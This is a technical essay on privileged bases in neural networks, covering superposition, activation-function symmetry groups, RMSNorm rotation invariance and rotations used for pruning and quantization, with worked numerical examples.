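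It is still unclear whether the predicted token itself matters. Guda emphasizes that the prediction direction lies 84° to 87° from the main axes of variance, but an angle this close to 90° needs no special explanation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to any given axis, and about 87° from the span of a dozen axes. Guda acknowledges that the study did not repeat the analysis with another token's row, or a random direction, in place of the predicted token's row. If those gave the same pattern, the prediction would be only a convenient reference point.

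### Coordinate axes and overcomplete sets

Each of the four criteria can also apply to a whole set of directions, in which case the size of the set matters. In a d-dimensional space, a privileged coordinate basis contains at most d directions, which in an MLP layer are the neurons. Superposition requires an overcomplete set, which has more than d directions, and none of them needs to lie along an axis.

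We can infer little about an overcomplete set of directions from evidence for a privileged coordinate basis. For example, trained transformers often have a few residual-stream coordinates with extreme values, but this does not show how the network arranges thousands of features. The comparison by de Varda and colleagues has the same limitation. They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and in most comparisons it matched much better than the models' own coordinates. But a rotated basis still has only d perpendicular axes, so the result does not show that there are more than d feature directions.

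The converse inference fails too. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can occur in a representation without a privileged basis, such as a word embedding. (The architecture itself can also prefer an overcomplete set, and one of Bird's activation functions has 48 preferred directions in a layer of 24 neurons.)

A test that examines coordinates one by one can completely miss an overcomplete set of privileged directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues treat the d entries of an activation vector as samples from a distribution, compute their kurtosis and average it over many tokens. If every feature has a random direction, the result should be 3, the value for a Gaussian. This is because a random direction can be drawn by rescaling d independent Gaussian numbers, and a weighted sum of such directions also has Gaussian entries. The result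 is the same however sparse the features are and however strongly later layers respond to them. A kurtosis above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged coordinate basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out other privileged directions, since we would expect the same value from a network that privileges 10,000 random ones.

Features that are nearly invisible along the coordinate axes can be visible along their own directions. Suppose a stream of 1,280 dimensions carries 10,000 features in random directions, and each feature independently has the value 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Over many inputs, the kurtosis would be about 3.03 along a coordinate axis and about 4.2 along a feature's own direction, despite interference from the other 9,999 features. A researcher who already knew the feature directions could confirm that they were unusual, but one who measured only along the axes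 would see almost no sign of the features.

### What a quadratic response can distinguish

The response of later layers could in principle reveal an overcomplete set, but only if it has the right mathematical form. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ + w₃|f₃·v|ᵖ + …),

where the fᵢ are feature directions of length 1, the weights wᵢ say how sensitive the network is to each, and F is a function of a single number, which we can take to be increasing. What matters is the power p. If p = 2, the response can single out no more than d axes, whatever the number of features.

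To see why, note that the sum is then a quadratic expression in the entries of v. We can write it as vᵀAv, where A is the symmetric matrix w₁f₁f₁ᵀ + w₂f₂f₂ᵀ + …, with d rows and d columns. A symmetric matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d of length 1, which satisfy Aeᵢ = λᵢeᵢ, and therefore

vᵀAv = λ₁(e₁·v)² + λ₂(e₂·v)² + … + λ_d(e_d·v)².

Among perturbations v of length 1, a direction can stand out from its neighbours, as a peak, a low point or a saddle, only if turning v slightly leaves the response unchanged to first order. This happens exactly when v is an eigenvector of A, meaning Av = λv for some number λ. If the eigenvalues are all different, exactly d axes satisfy this condition. If two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors satisfies it, so none of them stands out from the others. The response distinguishes at most d axes in either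 case.

A quadratic response also does not treat those axes equally. It peaks only along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, because turning from a weaker eigenvector towards that one always increases the response. In two dimensions, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, an equal mixture of the two eigenvectors gives a response of 2.5, while the weaker eigenvector alone gives 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that p = 2 cannot give every feature an advantage over every mixture. If the eigenvalues are unequal, some mixtures have more effect than the weakest feature, and if they are all equal, every direction has the same effect.

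A linear reader with the matrix W responds to a perturbation v with a change of Wv, whose squared length is vᵀWᵀWv. Even if W has many more than d rows, the size of the response depends only on the d-by-d matrix WᵀW, so it can single out at most d special directions. The same limit applies to a smooth nonlinear network under small perturbations, because its output changes by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of its derivatives at x. Averaging the squared changes over many inputs does not help, because an average of quadratic expressions is also quadratic. Finding more than d special directions from the size of the response requires perturbations large enough for the network's curvature to matter, or a comparison of the responses at different inputs.

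### Four directions in three dimensions

The simplest example in three dimensions has four feature directions, which point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners:

t₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3

t₂ = (1, −1, −1)/√3

t₃ = (−1, 1, −1)/√3

t₄ = (−1, −1, 1)/√3

The inner product of any two of the four vectors is −⅓, so a unit perturbation along t₁ has projections of 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓ onto them, and the squares add up to 1 + 3/9 = 4/3. A unit perturbation along the first coordinate axis has four projections of size 1/√3, and their squares also add up to 4/3. The sum is 4/3 for every v of length 1, because A is 4/3 times the identity matrix. Three perpendicular features with weights of 4/3, or a tetrahedron in any other orientation, would give the same A and therefore the same quadratic response.

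With p = 4, the directions separate:

| Direction of the perturbation | Sum of squared projections | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Corner vector, such as (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| Midway between two coordinate axes, such as (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Coordinate axis, such as (1, 0, 0) | 1.33 | 0.44 |

For a general perturbation v = (x, y, z) of length 1, the sum of fourth powers works out to

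4/9 + (16/9)(x²y² + y²z² + z²x²).

The last bracket is largest when x², y² and z² are all equal, which happens only along the four corner vectors and their opposites. The response therefore has four peak axes in three dimensions. The bracket is zero only along the coordinate axes, so the response is weakest in exactly the directions that a coordinate-wise test would examine. Fourth powers can produce these peaks because they give a smaller total when a perturbation is spread over several features. For example, an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a projection of 1/√2 onto each, so the fourth powers of the projections add up to only ½, while the squares still add up to 1.

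The same effect occurs with large sets of random vectors. *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* (Ge and Ma, 2017) studies the sum of fourth powers for n random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, where n is well above d but well below d². It proves that when d is large, the sum almost certainly has exactly 2n peaks among the unit vectors where it is at least slightly above its average. Each peak lies close to the direction of one of the n vectors or its opposite. The average over all directions is 3n, and the peaks have a height of about d². With 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the average is 30,000 and the peaks are about a million. As n approaches d², the average becomes comparable to the height of the peaks, and at roughly that point this way of finding the vectors stops working.

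A power above 2 makes it possible to single out an overcomplete set, but it does not show that one exists. For example, x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ peaks only along the three coordinate axes. To show that a network privileges more than d directions, one would have to find both a power above 2 and more than d such directions.

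## Which changes of basis an activation function allows

An activation function acts on each coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer separately, so the next matrix can undo only some changes of basis, and we can work out exactly which ones.

Let h = W₁x + b₁ be the list of inputs to the hidden neurons, so that the MLP computes W₂σ(h) + b₂. Multiplying W₁ and b₁ by an invertible matrix A replaces h with Ah. The next matrix can compensate for this if there is an invertible matrix B such that

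σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every h,

because W₂B⁻¹ then gives the same output as W₂ did before. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of σ. It is the symmetry group of the hidden layer. A acts on the neurons' inputs and B on their outputs, and the two need not be equal.

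### ReLU with two neurons

Suppose the layer has two ReLU neurons, and A has the rows (a, b) and (c, d). ReLU leaves h = (1, 0) unchanged, so the first column of B must be the ReLU of (a, c). ReLU turns h = (−1, 0) into (0, 0), so the ReLU of (−a, −c) must also be (0, 0), and neither a nor c can be negative. The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) give the same result for b and d. A therefore has no negative entries, so B = A.

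Next, take h = (1, −t) for a positive number t. ReLU turns this into (1, 0) whatever t is, so the first neuron must output a. But it receives a − bt, and if a and b are both positive, the ReLU of a − bt is smaller than a. So a or b must be zero, and by the same argument c or d must be zero. Since A is invertible, its rows are either (a, 0) and (0, d), which rescales the neurons, or (0, b) and (c, 0), which swaps and rescales them. In both cases, the nonzero entries are positive.

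All of these matrices work, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) turns (5, −2) into (−2, 10), and ReLU turns that into (0, 10). Applying ReLU first gives (5, 0), which the matrix also turns into (0, 10).

ReLU does not allow a rotation by 45°. It turns both (5, −2) and (5, 0) into (5, 0). If we rotate the two inputs first, they become about (4.95, 2.12) and (3.54, 3.54), and ReLU leaves both unchanged. No matrix B can turn (5, 0) into both of these vectors, and neither can a nonlinear function, because ReLU has already erased the difference between the two inputs in the original network.

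The condition has to hold for every h, but a network may have more freedom on a limited set of inputs. If two neurons receive only positive inputs, ReLU leaves those inputs unchanged, and the next matrix can undo any invertible mixing that keeps them positive.

### Other activation functions

Other activation functions rule out mixing too. If we differentiate both sides of the condition with respect to hⱼ, we get

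σ′((Ah)ᵢ) Aᵢⱼ = Bᵢⱼ σ′(hⱼ).

Suppose row i of A has two nonzero entries, Aᵢⱼ and Aᵢₖ. If we fix hⱼ at a value where the slope σ′ is not zero and vary hₖ, the right side stays constant. But (Ah)ᵢ on the left runs through all the real numbers, so the slope there changes unless σ is a straight line. Every row of A must therefore have exactly one nonzero entry when σ is not a straight line. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for activation functions that are differentiable except at a finite number of points.

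The allowed changes of basis therefore only reorder the neurons and rescale each one. The choice of σ affects only which rescalings are possible, and we can find these by solving σ(λz) = μσ(z) for a single neuron.

| Activation function | Allowed changes to the neurons' inputs | Compensating change to their outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, σ(z) = z | Every invertible matrix | The same matrix |
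| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering; multiplication by any positive λ | The same |
| Tanh | Reordering; changes of sign | The same |
| Sigmoid | Reordering | The same |
| GELU | Reordering | The same |
| Powers, σ(z) = zᵈ with d ≥ 2 | Reordering; multiplication by any nonzero λ | Reordering; multiplication by λᵈ |

GELU, which GPT-2 and many other transformers use, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. Its graph looks much like that of ReLU, but doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.84 to 1.95. Multiplying the input by λ multiplies the output by a constant only if Φ(λz) = cΦ(z) for some constant c and every z. If λ were negative, the left side would fall as z grows while the right side rose, so λ must be positive. Then, as z grows, the left side approaches 1 and the right side approaches c, so c = 1, which leaves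 only λ = 1. For large positive inputs, GELU is almost the same as ReLU, so scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by almost the same factor, provided the scaled input is also large.

For the sigmoid, the condition is slightly too strict because it rules out changing the sign of a neuron's input. That change turns an output of s into 1 − s, which the next layer can compensate for if it has a bias, and it doesn't mix neurons.

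In the entry for powers, a σ that squares each neuron's input singles out the coordinate axes because the next matrix receives every square separately. A rotation would introduce products such as h₁h₂, which no linear combination of squares can reproduce. A quadratic response that depends only on the sum of the squares cannot single out the axes.

Gated MLPs have a different kind of rescaling. In the SwiGLU blocks of Llama models, neuron j computes

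swish(gⱼ·x) × (uⱼ·x), where swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z).

A SwiGLU neuron has two reading directions, a gate gⱼ and an "up" direction uⱼ. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that multiplying uⱼ by c and dividing the neuron's output weights by c preserves the neuron's contribution without changing the gate. If the gate receives 1 and the up direction receives 3, the neuron outputs swish(1) × 3, or about 0.73 × 3 = 2.2. Doubling uⱼ doubles this output, and halving the output weights restores the original result. The gate can't be rescaled this way, because swish(2) is about 1.76 and twice swish(1) is about 1.46.

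These rescalings leave every neuron's axis in place but make its units arbitrary. Kim proves that rescaling a set of such neurons can put them in any order of gradient size without changing what the network computes, as long as their gradients are not zero. A large gradient is therefore poor evidence that a neuron matters more than its neighbours.

### Recovering the axes from the symmetries

ReLU's symmetry group alone determines the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues prove this using rays, which are half-lines that start at the origin. A matrix is in ReLU's group exactly when it maps the set of positive coordinate rays to itself. Conversely, if every matrix in the group maps the same finite set of rays to itself, each ray in that set lies along a coordinate axis, in the positive or negative direction.

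This is because rescaling one neuron by different positive factors sends any direction that mixes it with other neurons to infinitely many directions. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of (1, 1) by t gives (t, 1), which is a new direction for each t. ReLU's symmetries therefore cannot all preserve a finite overcomplete set that includes mixtures of neurons, such as the four corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions.

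This argument depends on the rescalings, so it does not apply to GELU, whose group contains only permutations. Permutations fix the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and map the set of all equal mixtures of two neurons to itself. GELU's group still excludes changes of basis that mix neurons, but we could not identify the neuron axes from the group alone.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that their theorem might justify the common practice of interpreting individual neurons. Because the theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones, it does not prove this by itself, so they also ran experiments.

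### Rotating a trained network

In one experiment, they trained a five-layer convolutional network to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then multiplied the inputs to one layer's ReLUs by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. In a convolutional network, the matrix mixes channels, which play the role of neurons. Over ten trials, the network lost much less accuracy when the matrix came from ReLU's group than when it was a random orthogonal matrix. This agrees with the algebra, since the next layer's weights can exactly undo any matrix from the group.

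Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took a similar network with 92% accuracy, rotated its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on for several layers. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when they froze the same layers at random weights.

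A network could still learn in a rotated basis. If we placed a fixed rotation O before each ReLU at the start of training, the network could learn the weights OᵀW₁ instead of W₁ and compute the same function. The rotations in these experiments did harm because training had already fitted the weights to the neuron axes.

### Comparing separately trained networks

A basis can be privileged in every network but carry different features in each. Godfrey and colleagues tested how much networks trained from different random starting points differ by feeding the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers. They trained only a "stitching" matrix between the two halves. Across 32 pairs of networks with an average accuracy of 91.3%, an unrestricted matrix nearly preserved this accuracy. A matrix that could only reorder and rescale channels lowered accuracy by less than 10% at all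 but one of the layers. Low-rank matrices did worse, although they have more adjustable parameters. The symmetries of ReLU thus seem to account for much, but not all, of the difference between the networks.

Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two networks to maximize the total correlation between partners. If the networks had the same neurons in a different order, the correlation would be close to 1. It was far below that and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

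Earlier results looked more promising. Researchers reordered one network's neurons to match another's, averaged the two networks' weights, and found that the averaged network worked better when the networks were wider. But Brown and colleagues found a similar improvement with width when they averaged a trained network with a random one, so wide networks may tolerate more noise in their weights whether or not their neurons match.

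The activation function therefore limits how a network can mix its neurons, but it does not determine which features they represent. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that superposition explains part of the mismatch between different networks' neurons. If the networks pack their extra features into a layer differently, no reordering will make the neurons match.

### Interpretable units with and without a final ReLU

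Earlier, Bau and colleagues found that single neurons in an image classifier are easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. Godfrey and colleagues asked whether this depends on the activation function. They took three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs: an ordinary ResNet-50, a version without the ReLU that normally follows each residual addition, and a ConvNeXt, which has no activation function there either. They counted a channel as interpretable if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled with some concept. The threshold was low, with the shared area needing to be only 4% of the combined area.

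They then gradually rotated the channels towards a random orthogonal basis. The share of interpretable channels fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed about the same in the version without the final ReLU, and rose in the ConvNeXt. This is a useful comparison for transformers, whose residual stream has no activation function on it either.

Two things weaken this evidence, however. Both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable channels in any basis, so a change of basis could not reduce the number by as much. Removing the ReLU also allows activations to be negative. Mixing non-negative activations that are often zero may make them harder to match to a concept, even if training has not placed any particular features on the axes.

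### Moving or removing the preferred directions

In Bird's spotlight experiments, trained activations clustered around the preferred directions of the activation function, not around the coordinate axes. Leaving out a correction for overlapping directions, the function was

σ(x) = tanh(max(0, b₁·x))b₁ + tanh(max(0, b₂·x))b₂ + …,

where the vectors bᵢ are the preferred directions. If they are the coordinate axes and their opposites, this is ordinary tanh. Other choices rotate the preferred directions or change their number.

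Rotating the activation function's axes is a weaker test than it seems. If R is the rotation, the new function is Rσ(Rᵀx), and a layer that uses it computes W₂Rσ(RᵀW₁x). An ordinary tanh layer with weights RᵀW₁ and W₂R computes the same function. Bird also used plain gradient descent with momentum and Gaussian initial weights, neither of which favours any orientation, so we should expect the clusters to rotate with the function. The result confirms that the coordinate axes have no special status of their own, but the algebra already implies this.

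Changing the number of preferred directions is more informative, because in general no change of weights can turn the resulting function back into ordinary tanh. Activations clustered around the preferred directions when there were 40 in ten dimensions, but tended to avoid them when there were 96 in 24 dimensions. The clusters in 24 dimensions were so diffuse that Bird had to widen the cone used to detect them to about 53° on each side. When there was one more preferred direction than dimensions, activations avoided the preferred directions in small networks and aligned with them in large ones. Changing the activation function therefore changes where activations gather, but we cannot predict from its preferred directions alone whether activations will align with them or avoid them.

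A few hand-picked directions also seemed meaningful. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, and Bird interprets it as representing the presence of sky or water. Other preferred directions showed no such pattern.

In later experiments, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, removed the preferred directions altogether. The isotropic version of tanh changes the length of a vector but not its direction:

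f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖.

It agrees with ordinary tanh along the coordinate axes, where both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). Elsewhere they differ. Ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76), and the isotropic version turns it into (0.63, 0.63). For every rotation or reflection R, f(Rx) = Rf(x), so a later matrix can undo any orthogonal change of basis even though f is nonlinear. (The proof that rules out mixing does not apply, because f does not act on each coordinate separately.)

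Bird trained five autoencoders with each function to reconstruct CIFAR photographs through a layer of 18 neurons, again with no activation function before that layer. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the coordinate axes or diagonally between them. The number of activation vectors close to the planes spanned by pairs of axes rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 at the end. With isotropic tanh, the number stayed at about 2,000, and the activations remained more evenly spread. Leaky ReLU and an isotropic version of it differed in a similar way.

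Some deeper isotropic networks did form clusters, but at angles unrelated to the axes. Bird attributes these clusters to the data or the task, which is plausible because an isotropic function allows clustering but doesn't favor alignment with the axes. The evidence is mainly density plots from small autoencoders, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger networks with other tasks.

A layer with an isotropic activation function no longer has neurons in the usual sense. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, demonstrates this with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix W₂ as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ is zero except on its diagonal. Without biases, a network with two hidden layers then satisfies

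W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x)) = (W₃R) f(Λ f((QᵀW₁)x)).

On the right, each neuron in the first hidden layer feeds only one neuron in the second, but the network computes the same function. In 20 image classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this change altered the outputs by less than 0.001%, about as much as expected from rounding. Removing the half of the second layer's neurons with the smallest entries in Λ altered the outputs by about 4%.

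The weights of such a network can still single out directions, namely the columns of R and Q. Orthogonal changes of basis on either side of W₂ preserve the diagonal entries of Λ, and if these are all different and nonzero, they determine the matching columns up to sign. But the columns of each matrix are perpendicular, so they form a basis for their hidden layer and can't form an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than dimensions.

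### From the hidden layer to the residual stream

In a transformer, the restrictions on A apply to the MLP's hidden layer but not to the residual stream, because W₁ can cancel a change of basis in the stream before σ acts. The neuron axes are not axes of the stream, although the rows of W₁ may still carry information about how the neurons use the stream.

Ordinary ResNets are different because they apply a ReLU to the stream itself. Godfrey and colleagues show that such a network still allows its channels to be reordered and rescaled if the change is the same at every block along the stream. Transformer blocks do not end in an activation function. When Godfrey and colleagues stitched together pairs of vision transformers between blocks, reordering and rescaling the coordinates led to large losses in accuracy, as they had expected.

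Networks with residual streams can nevertheless learn similar coordinates in their later layers when their early blocks are the same. Brown and colleagues trained ConvNeXts and vision transformers that had the same frozen first two blocks but started with different random weights in the later ones. The later layers matched much better, coordinate by coordinate, than those of networks trained entirely separately. One explanation is that the stream carries the coordinates of the early blocks forward, and the later blocks learn to read and write in them.

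## Normalization and the freedom to rotate the residual stream

The residual stream vector passes through normalization before it reaches any matrix that could undo a change of basis, so which changes are possible depends on how normalization affects the changed vector. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, is compatible with all rotations and reflections but almost no other changes of basis.

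### Following a rotation through the network

Without its learned gains, RMSNorm computes n(x) = x/rms(x), where rms(x) is the length of x divided by √d. An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖². The divisor is the same before and after the rotation, and therefore

n(Qx) = Qn(x).

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) uses this identity to prove what it calls computational invariance, meaning that a transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function after the following changes.

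| Part of the network | Change to the weights | Value in the rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding E | QE | Qx instead of x |
| Normalization | None | Qn(x) instead of n(x) |
| Input matrices W_in of attention and MLP layers | W_inQᵀ | W_inQᵀQn(x) = W_in n(x), as before |
| Output matrices W_out and output biases b_out | QW_out and Qb_out | Qz instead of the layer's output z |
| Skip connection | None | Qx + Qz = Q(x + z) |
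| Unembedding U | UQᵀ | UQᵀQn(x) = Un(x), as before |

The third row shows that each softmax and activation function receives exactly the same inputs as in the original network, so the proof works for any nonlinearity inside a layer. In the fifth row, the stream is again Q times the original, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

For example, the rotation Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns x = (3, 1) into (1, 3). Both vectors have a root mean square of √5, so RMSNorm gives (1.34, 0.45) for the first and (0.45, 1.34) for the second. The rotation also turns the reading direction (1, 2) into (−1, 2). The readout is √5 ≈ 2.24 both before the rotation (1.34 + 2·0.45) and after it (−0.45 + 2·1.34).

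As with any change of basis in the stream, all layers must share one Q. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation at each block because the main axes of variation differed between blocks. To convert between coordinates, they had to add a matrix to every skip connection, which no existing weight matrix could absorb.

### Why a general invertible matrix fails

Suppose we replace Q with an arbitrary invertible matrix M and give each reader the weights WM⁻¹. The reader then receives

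WM⁻¹n(Mx) = Wx/rms(Mx),

when it should receive Wx/rms(x). The result is off by the factor rms(x)/rms(Mx). If M doubles the first coordinate, this factor is 0.52 for x = (3, 1) and 0.88 for x = (1, 3). We could correct a constant factor in the weights, but not one that changes with the input.

Another compensating matrix would not help. It would have to be the inverse of a matrix B with n(Mx) = Bn(x) for every x. Then Bx and Mx would always point the same way, which is possible only if B = kM for some positive number k. Substituting this gives rms(Mx) = rms(x)/k, so M must stretch every vector by the same factor. The only matrices that do so are rotations and reflections, possibly multiplied by a constant. (The normalization cancels the constant, apart from a tiny number that implementations add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.)

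Elhage and colleagues' 2023 claim that one can apply an arbitrary full-rank matrix to the stream is therefore correct only if we leave out normalization. Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) make a similar slip in *KroQuant* when they review earlier work. They include general invertible matrices among the transformations that one can merge into a language model's weights through RMSNorm, although they state in their appendix that RMSNorm commutes only with orthogonal matrices.

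*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) ranks network components by the transformations they allow. Linear layers allow any full-rank matrix, RMSNorm allows orthogonal matrices and GELU allows only reorderings. The residual stream passes through a normalization before every linear layer, so the normalization limits which transformations of the stream are allowed.

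### Learned gains

Let G be the diagonal matrix of RMSNorm's learned gains, one for each coordinate. A layer that reads through W then receives WGn(x). We can replace W with WG and set all the gains to 1 without changing the output, then rotate as before. We do this for each normalization layer, multiplying its gains into the matrices that read from it. The last layer's gains go into the unembedding, so a model that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding now needs two.

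If we keep the gains separate, the rotated network needs QGQᵀ in place of G, and QGQᵀ must also be diagonal. For gains of 2 and 1 and the rotation above, QGQᵀ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and a list of two gains cannot store the off-diagonal entries. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one normalization layer, Q must be a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and may flip some of their signs. In five public models, Sweeney found individual layers in which up to 345 coordinates shared a gain with another coordinate, but no pair had matching gains in all layers.

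Even this smaller freedom matters when copying parts of one model into another. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and moved a small set of fine-tuned weight changes to the relabelled version. Accuracy on a sentiment task was 94.4% when the transfer included the sign flips, close to the original 94.5%. Without them it was 52.3%, no better than the model without fine-tuning.

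Folding the gains into the weight matrices that follow them leaves the model's function unchanged, so the gains make the coordinate axes special only in how the model stores its weights. But Gemma 2 and some other models also normalize each layer's output just before adding it to the stream. No matrix comes between those gains and the addition, so the existing weights cannot absorb a general rotation.

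### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm subtracts the average of x's entries, which is the inner product of x with (1, 1, …, 1) divided by d. This removes exactly the component of x along the all-ones direction, so no reader receives it. LayerNorm therefore does privilege one direction, but only by discarding the component along it.

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which removes the component along the all-ones direction. Most rotations move that direction, so LayerNorm removes the wrong component from the rotated vector. For example, subtracting the average turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). If a rotation Q takes (3, 1) to (1, 3), subtracting the average after rotating gives (−1, 1), while subtracting it before rotating gives Q(1, −1) = (1.4, 0.2).

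Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into earlier weights. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the average from a vector. They multiply the embedding and every output matrix by C, and the output biases must be multiplied by C too. Every vector written to the stream then has an average of zero, and so does their sum. LayerNorm's subtraction now has no effect, and dividing by the standard deviation is the same as dividing by the root mean square. The gains go into the next matrix, and any constant that LayerNorm adds goes into the next bias. This leaves RMSNorm, so the stream can be rotated by any orthogonal Q.

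If we leave LayerNorm in its original form, gains included, the only changes allowed are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. Flipping only some signs would change the average that LayerNorm subtracts. Sweeney tested this on GPT-2, where independent sign flips changed the output scores by as much as 105.8. Permitted relabellings of seven other models changed the scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

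Bouquet and colleagues compared six kinds of normalization. They took 32 random vectors with 64 entries each, rotated them, normalized them, rotated them back and recorded the largest difference from normalizing without a rotation. The last column of the table follows from the algebra, not from their measurements.

| Normalization | What it does | Largest deviation | Can fixed weights absorb the difference? |
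|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Divides by the root mean square | 0.0000017 | There is none |
| LayerNorm | Also subtracts the average | 0.92 | Yes |
| BatchNorm | Standardizes each coordinate over a batch of inputs | 1.3 | Yes, once training has fixed the statistics |
| GroupNorm | Normalizes groups of coordinates separately | 2.1 | No |
| AdaLN | LayerNorm with scales and shifts computed from a second input | 4.2 | No |
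| AdaRMSNorm | RMSNorm with scales computed in the same way | 4.4 | No |

A large deviation does not by itself show that the network has privileged axes. LayerNorm deviates by almost 1 in this test, yet a transformer that uses it can be rotated freely after some rearrangement. Image-generating transformers, however, use AdaLN to adjust the gains to the current step of the generation process. No fixed matrix can absorb these changing gains, so the architecture does privilege the coordinate axes of those models.

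### An inner product without axes

If we could also rewrite the normalization formula, any invertible matrix M would be allowed. In the new coordinates y = Mx, the original squared length is yᵀSy, where S = M⁻ᵀM⁻¹, so a normalization that used this expression would divide by the same number as the original. The symmetric matrix S defines an inner product, and therefore lengths and angles. RMSNorm fixes S as the identity, and S equals the identity exactly when M is orthogonal.

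Fixing S removes about half of the free parameters in the change of basis. For d = 4,096, a typical width, an invertible matrix has d² = 16,777,216 free parameters. Fixing S removes d(d + 1)/2 = 8,390,656 of them, which leaves d(d − 1)/2 = 8,386,560 for the orthogonal matrix. Allowing uniform scaling would add one more. With LayerNorm, a rotation can act freely only on the 4,095 dimensions that readers receive, which leaves 8,382,465.

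Normalization therefore removes about half the freedom without singling out any direction. If f and g are distinct directions of length 1, and u is f − g rescaled to length 1, the reflection I − 2uuᵀ swaps f and g. Normalization does fix the angles between features. For a dictionary D and any orthogonal Q, QD has the same lengths and angles as D, and every dictionary with those lengths and angles can be written this way. Cosine similarity between features, which a linear reader leaves arbitrary, thus has a definite meaning in a transformer with RMSNorm.

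Normalization is nonlinear, so it makes features interact. A reader that takes only the first coordinate of the normalized vector receives 1.41 for x = (3, 0) but 0.85 for x = (3, 4), even though it doesn't read the second coordinate. In a larger space, however, any other perpendicular component of length 4 would reduce the readout by the same proportion, because the divisor depends only on the sum of squares, which is the same in every orthonormal basis. The sum of squares is a quadratic response whose eigenvalues are all equal, so it doesn't single out any direction.

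The direction of x itself is an exception, because making x longer leaves n(x) unchanged, while a small perturbation in any perpendicular direction changes it. But the direction of x is different for every input, so it cannot serve as a fixed feature direction.

### Directions that matter more in a trained model

A trained network can use some directions more than others, even though the architecture allows every rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated each block's activations onto their principal components and deleted the components with the least variance. Removing 25% of the dimensions of Llama-2 70B this way raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 3.32 to 4.60. When they had earlier tried deleting the columns or rows with the smallest norm in the original coordinates, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions.

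The importance of a direction depends on how sensitive the output is to it, as well as on its variance. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) estimated this sensitivity in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. Among perturbations that caused the same reconstruction error, those along directions with a higher estimated sensitivity generally changed the output probabilities more. Using both variance and estimated sensitivity to choose what to delete reduced the divergence from the original output probabilities from 1.58 to 0.94 at 30% compression of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

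These preferences are properties of the learned weights, so if we rotate the network, they rotate too. They also provide little information about an overcomplete dictionary, because the method summarizes sensitivity in one d-by-d matrix, which can single out at most d axes.

### Rotating a model to store it in four bits

Engineers rotate language models to make them easier to quantize, that is, to store with fewer bits per number. A simple four-bit scheme divides the largest entry of a vector by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every entry to the nearest multiple of that step. For (70, 4, 4, −4) the step size is 10, so the rounded vector is (70, 0, 0, 0). Activation vectors in language models also often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest.

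A Hadamard matrix is an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value, so it spreads a large coordinate across all the coordinates. The four-dimensional Hadamard matrix turns this vector into (37, 37, 37, 29). The step size is now about 5.3, and rounding followed by the inverse rotation gives roughly (68.7, 5.3, 5.3, −5.3), which preserves the small entries with some error.

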